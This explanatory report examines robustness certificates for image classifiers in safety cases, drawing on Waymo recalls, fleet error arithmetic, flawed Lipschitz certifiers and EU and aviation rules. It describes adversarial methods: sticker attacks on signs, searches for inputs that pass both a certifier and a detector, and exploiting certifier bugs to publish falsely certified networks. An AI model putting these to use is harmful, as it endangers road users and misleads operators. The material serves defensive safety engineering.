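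A pixel certificate could not have prevented a planning error, and it might have made recognition harder. Suppose a classifier labels each camera image "open lane" or "closed lane". From far away, a traffic cone might cover only four pixels. If it changes each of their three colour values by half the full range, it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 × √12, or about 1.7. If the classifier is certified to answer "open lane" for every image within a distance of 3 from the image without the cone, it must still answer "open lane" when the cone is there. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with digits.

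Other Waymo recalls involve errors that even a classifier that was always right would not have prevented, because the cars noticed a hazard and then responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

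Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators opened a new inquiry into the school-bus problem in November, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That can be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because lane closures are a small part of all driving.

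### Certificates, reporting and attacks

None of the four systems is recorded as having a robustness certificate, so these records can't show whether certified classifiers fail more or less often in use than ordinary ones. Certified classifiers may be in use elsewhere, but the networks that Cohen, Franco, Alhamoud and their colleagues tested classified research datasets and were not part of working products.

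Four cases also can't show how common each cause is. Investigators look closely at fatal crashes, companies file recalls for defects they have identified, and researchers study models that many hospitals use. A wrong answer that does no visible harm may leave no public record. The recall filing lists 13 occasions when Waymo's cars entered roadworks but doesn't give the number of closures they handled correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

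Even careful studies miss some errors. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case and the patient never received treatment, the model's low score counted as correct.

Deliberate attacks would be even harder to find. If an attacker had slightly altered an image, an investigator would see an ordinary picture with a wrong answer, and could identify the cause only if the operator had kept the exact input and someone had checked it for tampering. None of the errors in these four records is attributed to an attacker, but that is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

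## What a safety case needs beyond a certificate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For a certified classifier, the argument has to combine several claims, and a robustness certificate supports only one. A program that reads speed-limit signs from a car's camera illustrates the other claims.

### Four claims

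| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The reader is accurate across its defined operating conditions | Labelled readings from each of those conditions |
| Small changes to an image do not change the answer | Certificates, from software that computes them correctly |
| The system recognises inputs outside its operating conditions | Trials with kinds of input that the engineers kept out of training |
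| The car responds safely when the system rejects an input | Simulation, track tests and trials with drivers |

The operational design domain is a written description of the conditions in which the reader may be used, such as the countries, types of road, weather and cameras. Average accuracy over the whole domain can hide a serious weakness. If 1% of readings are taken in fog and the reader gets all of those wrong, its overall accuracy can still be 99%.

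Mangal and colleagues point out that standard statistical results, such as Hoeffding's inequality, connect certified accuracy on a test set with the true figure. The same inequality applies to standard accuracy. With n randomly chosen labelled readings and 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true one. For 10,000 readings, that is 1.4 percentage points. But only about 100 of those readings would come from fog, and for them the margin is 13.6 points. The engineers therefore need to collect foggy readings on purpose.

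A certificate can support the second claim before release, through certified accuracy on a test set. It can also support it during use, if the system rejects readings it can't certify or passes them to a person. Certification during use has to be fast. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture by smoothing, and at that rate 100,000 readings would take 127 days of computing. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for this purpose and favour Lipschitz networks.

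The safety case must also justify the certified radius by showing that the changes engineers are worried about, such as sensor noise, are smaller than the radius. A sticker on the sign probably changes the image by more than that.

Engineers testing the third claim cannot list every unfamiliar input, but they can collect many kinds, such as foreign signs, weight limits and numbers on advertisements, and keep some kinds aside until the final test. Otherwise, the measured detection rate may apply only to the kinds the detector's designers considered. Some detection methods come with guarantees, but most of these guarantees are still weak.

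The fourth claim is necessary because rejecting an input can be dangerous too. If the speed limit falls from 50 to 30 and the reader rejects the new sign, the rejection does as much harm as a misreading if the car continues at 50. The car could instead consult a map, slow down or alert the driver, but maps go out of date, sudden braking can cause a collision, and drivers may not be paying attention. Rejections can also come in bursts, for example when fog hides every sign on a road. Mangal and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit failed certificate checks to make a system less useful, so the car's response to a rejection must be safe even when someone causes the rejection on purpose.

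### Why the claims need separate evidence

Each claim can be true while another is false. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but rarely right. Yang and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network was accurate on ordinary images but failed on every attacked one. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had a label for objects it couldn't identify, but no cautious response to them.

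A certificate of robustness can also be evidence of accuracy. In Franco and colleagues' experiments, certificates helped to identify right answers on familiar traffic signs, but hardly at all on rescaled ones. A safety case can use certificates this way only if someone has measured how well they predict accuracy in the conditions where the system will work.

Some aviation networks allow a stronger kind of proof because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and people can write a rule for the right answer in those terms. Nobody can write an exact rule for which pixels make up a speed-limit sign. In their 2017 paper *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked such rules on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching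 from the left. They also found an input for which another rule failed. They checked stability separately, around a handful of individual inputs.

These proofs cover only the networks' advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move and respond, which engineers had tested in simulation.

### A sign reader with 100,000 readings a day

Suppose a fleet of cars reads 100,000 signs a day, and 2,000 of those readings (2%) are of unfamiliar inputs. If a fifth of these 2,000 readings are wrong yet certified, 400 wrong readings a day pass a certificate check. Adding an out-of-distribution detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs would reduce that to 40 a day.

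The figure of 40 assumes that the detector's misses are independent of the classifier's certified errors, so that the detector catches 90% of the 400 certified errors, the same share as for unfamiliar inputs overall. The overall rate doesn't guarantee this, because the detector misses 200 of the 2,000 unfamiliar inputs, and anywhere from none to all of those 200 could be certified errors.

| Certified errors caught, of 400 | Other unfamiliar inputs caught, of 1,600 | Overall detection rate | Certified errors left |
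|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,400 | 90% | 0 |
| 360 | 1,440 | 90% | 40 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 90% | 100 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 90% | 200 |

The last two rows are plausible if the detector and the classifier rely on the same features. A round weight-limit sign showing 30 looks much like a 30 speed-limit sign. This resemblance could make the classifier's wrong answer stable and make the sign look familiar to the detector. Stoica and colleagues' detector had similar difficulty with unfamiliar digits.

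An attacker can break the assumption by searching for an input that passes both checks. Meinke and colleagues' attacks on outlier exposure show how completely such a search can defeat a detector that works well on unaltered images.

Engineers can measure the detector's catch rate instead of assuming it by running the detector on known certified errors. If it catches 360 of 400, the true rate is probably between 87% and 93%, which would leave 28 to 52 errors a day. This estimate holds only while new errors resemble the ones tested. The share of unfamiliar inputs can also change. If snow raises it from 2% to 20% and the other rates stay the same, 400 certified errors a day will get past the detector instead of 40.

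Errors also come in groups. A car may photograph the same sign ten times as it approaches, and a detector that misses the first image will probably miss the others because they are nearly the same. Forty wrong readings could therefore come from only four signs, and requiring several readings to agree would do little to prevent such errors.

The detector also rejects some familiar signs. If it accepts 95% of them, it rejects 4,900 of the 98,000 familiar readings a day, along with 1,800 unfamiliar ones. Nearly three-quarters of these 6,700 daily rejections are false alarms, and the fleet's cars have to respond safely to all of them. Engineers could reduce false alarms by loosening the threshold, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar signs.

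Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch mistakes on familiar signs. One of Franco and colleagues' networks gave wrong but certified answers on 1% of familiar test images at the most useful radius. At that rate, there would be 980 certified errors a day here on familiar signs, far more than the 40 that remain among unfamiliar inputs.

### When the certificate itself is false

The calculation so far assumes that every certificate is valid. A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input at which the classifier isn't robust. Even if a method is proved sound, the program that implements it can contain mistakes.

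*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* reported in 2025 a programming error in a certifier that Klas Leino, one of Mangal's co-authors, had developed with colleagues for Lipschitz networks. The paper's test used an MNIST network trained to 98.45% accuracy with no protection against attacks. The researchers repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network's true sensitivity stayed about the same, but the error made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant that was much too small.

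The certified radius is a margin divided by that constant, so the radii became much too large. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers then attacked the network and, for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, found an altered version within that radius that changed its answer. Someone could publish such a network online with a high certified accuracy, and anyone who checked it with the same program would get the same false result.

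A second programming error made the program certify an input at any radius if every class had the same score. The margin is zero in that case, so no certificate is possible. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for an image that produced equal scores.

The third flaw came from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and can round very small ones to zero. In common 32-bit arithmetic, for example, squaring 10⁻³⁰ gives zero. For networks with extremely small weights, the certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the answer.

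Some certifiers are unsound by design. Many estimate the Lipschitz constant by power iteration, an iterative approximation that can stop below the true value. If the true constant is 1 and the margin is 0.5, the certified radius should be 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.35. With an estimate of 0.9, the certifier reports 0.39, and the extra distance is unproven.

To avoid these problems, the researchers wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. It uses exact fractions and a method that always gives an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the older program. After spending 17 minutes computing the constants, it took about 8 milliseconds per image, a rate that would certify 100,000 images in under 15 minutes.

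The new certifier handles only simple, fully connected networks, which perform poorly on harder tasks. Its CIFAR-10 network had 57.7% standard accuracy and 36.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. The best unverified Lipschitz network at the time had a certified accuracy of 78.1%. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't fully cover the real network, which rounds its calculations.

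Bound propagation has similar problems. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark, designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong. The error rate may be lower on ordinary networks. Le and Cao also report that the same problem produced different results on different hardware in the 2025 neural network verification competition.

Each certificate from Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. A system that issues 100,000 certificates a day could therefore issue up to 100 false ones a day on average. A false certificate overstates the radius within which the classifier's answer stays the same, but the answer itself may still be correct.

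Engineers can look for false certificates by attacking certified inputs within the stated radius. One successful attack disproves an input's certificate, and attacks in the MNIST experiment disproved the certificates for thousands of images. Failed attacks don't prove that the certifier is sound, so a safety case that depends heavily on certificates also needs evidence that the certifier's code is correct, such as a formal proof. It must also record the hardware and software versions that produced the certificates.

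### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act treats accuracy and robustness as separate requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

The Act uses "robustness" more broadly than researchers do when they certify a classifier. In Article 15, the word covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve it. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires measures against them "where appropriate". A robustness certificate could therefore help a provider meet the cybersecurity requirement and part of the robustness requirement, but not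 the accuracy requirement. The article doesn't specify a norm, radius or minimum accuracy, or mention detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

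Article 15 will not apply directly to aircraft or to the sign reader in a car, because the EU regulates both mainly through laws for their own industries. When the European Commission writes new aviation rules, the Act requires it to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account.

The Act also leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows these official technical standards, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard that explains what level of accuracy or robustness is appropriate.

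Two international documents are relevant, but neither creates that legal presumption. The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, so it mainly concerns the claim about stability. The 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI in road vehicles. Its wider scope includes unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component, and it is closer to what the sign reader's safety case needs.

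In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a general framework for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

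EASA's approach covers assurance of the AI itself, human factors and reducing the remaining safety risks, so evidence about the network is only one part of it. Developers also have to define the conditions in which the machine-learning component will operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says the agency gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for that component. This is a practical problem because engineers can't test accuracy across the operating conditions, or detect inputs outside them, until they have defined those conditions precisely.

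### Are certificates worth having?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. Their main concern is how people will use certificates. They expect operators to drop other precautions, and they worry that people without technical training will not know how little the guarantee covers. They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data, where critics have warned that companies could use formal guarantees as advertising.

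Mangal and colleagues treat norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement. They defend certification as a way out of the long cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others soon break it. A valid certificate also rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet. They think certification is most useful when engineers train the network for it, because certifying ordinary networks afterwards is slow and often fails.

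They also cite studies of vision systems that control machines, in which more accurate networks led to stronger formal safety guarantees for the whole system. In one of those studies, networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at inputs where they were robust. From these results, they infer that better robustness can make the whole system safer. Whether that holds depends on the conditions, as the rescaled traffic signs show, and it would need testing for each system.

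Cullen and colleagues concede that even incomplete protection has some value. Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact of certification is unclear, that few companies have adopted it, and that practitioners knowingly deploy models that remain open to attack. They also acknowledge criticism that norm balls limit attackers to small changes but let them alter every pixel. Real attackers can make large changes, and many of them can't control the whole image. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, makes a large change to one area but can't control the rest of the camera image.

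The two papers agree on what a valid certificate proves. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how people behave. Cullen and colleagues predict that certificates will make operators complacent, but they support this with reasoning and comparisons, not observations of companies that use certified models. If operators keep their other safeguards, a certificate adds protection against small attacks but lowers accuracy somewhat and takes more computing. If they remove the detector because the sign reader's readings are certified, certified errors on unfamiliar inputs rise from 40 a day to 400.

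To reduce the risk of misuse, Cullen and colleagues suggest that researchers test certification on data that resembles real use and report the computing time and memory it requires, so that operators can judge whether it suits them. They also suggest that developers open certification software to inspection and carefully check its code and proofs, which might have exposed the flaws in the Lipschitz certifier earlier.
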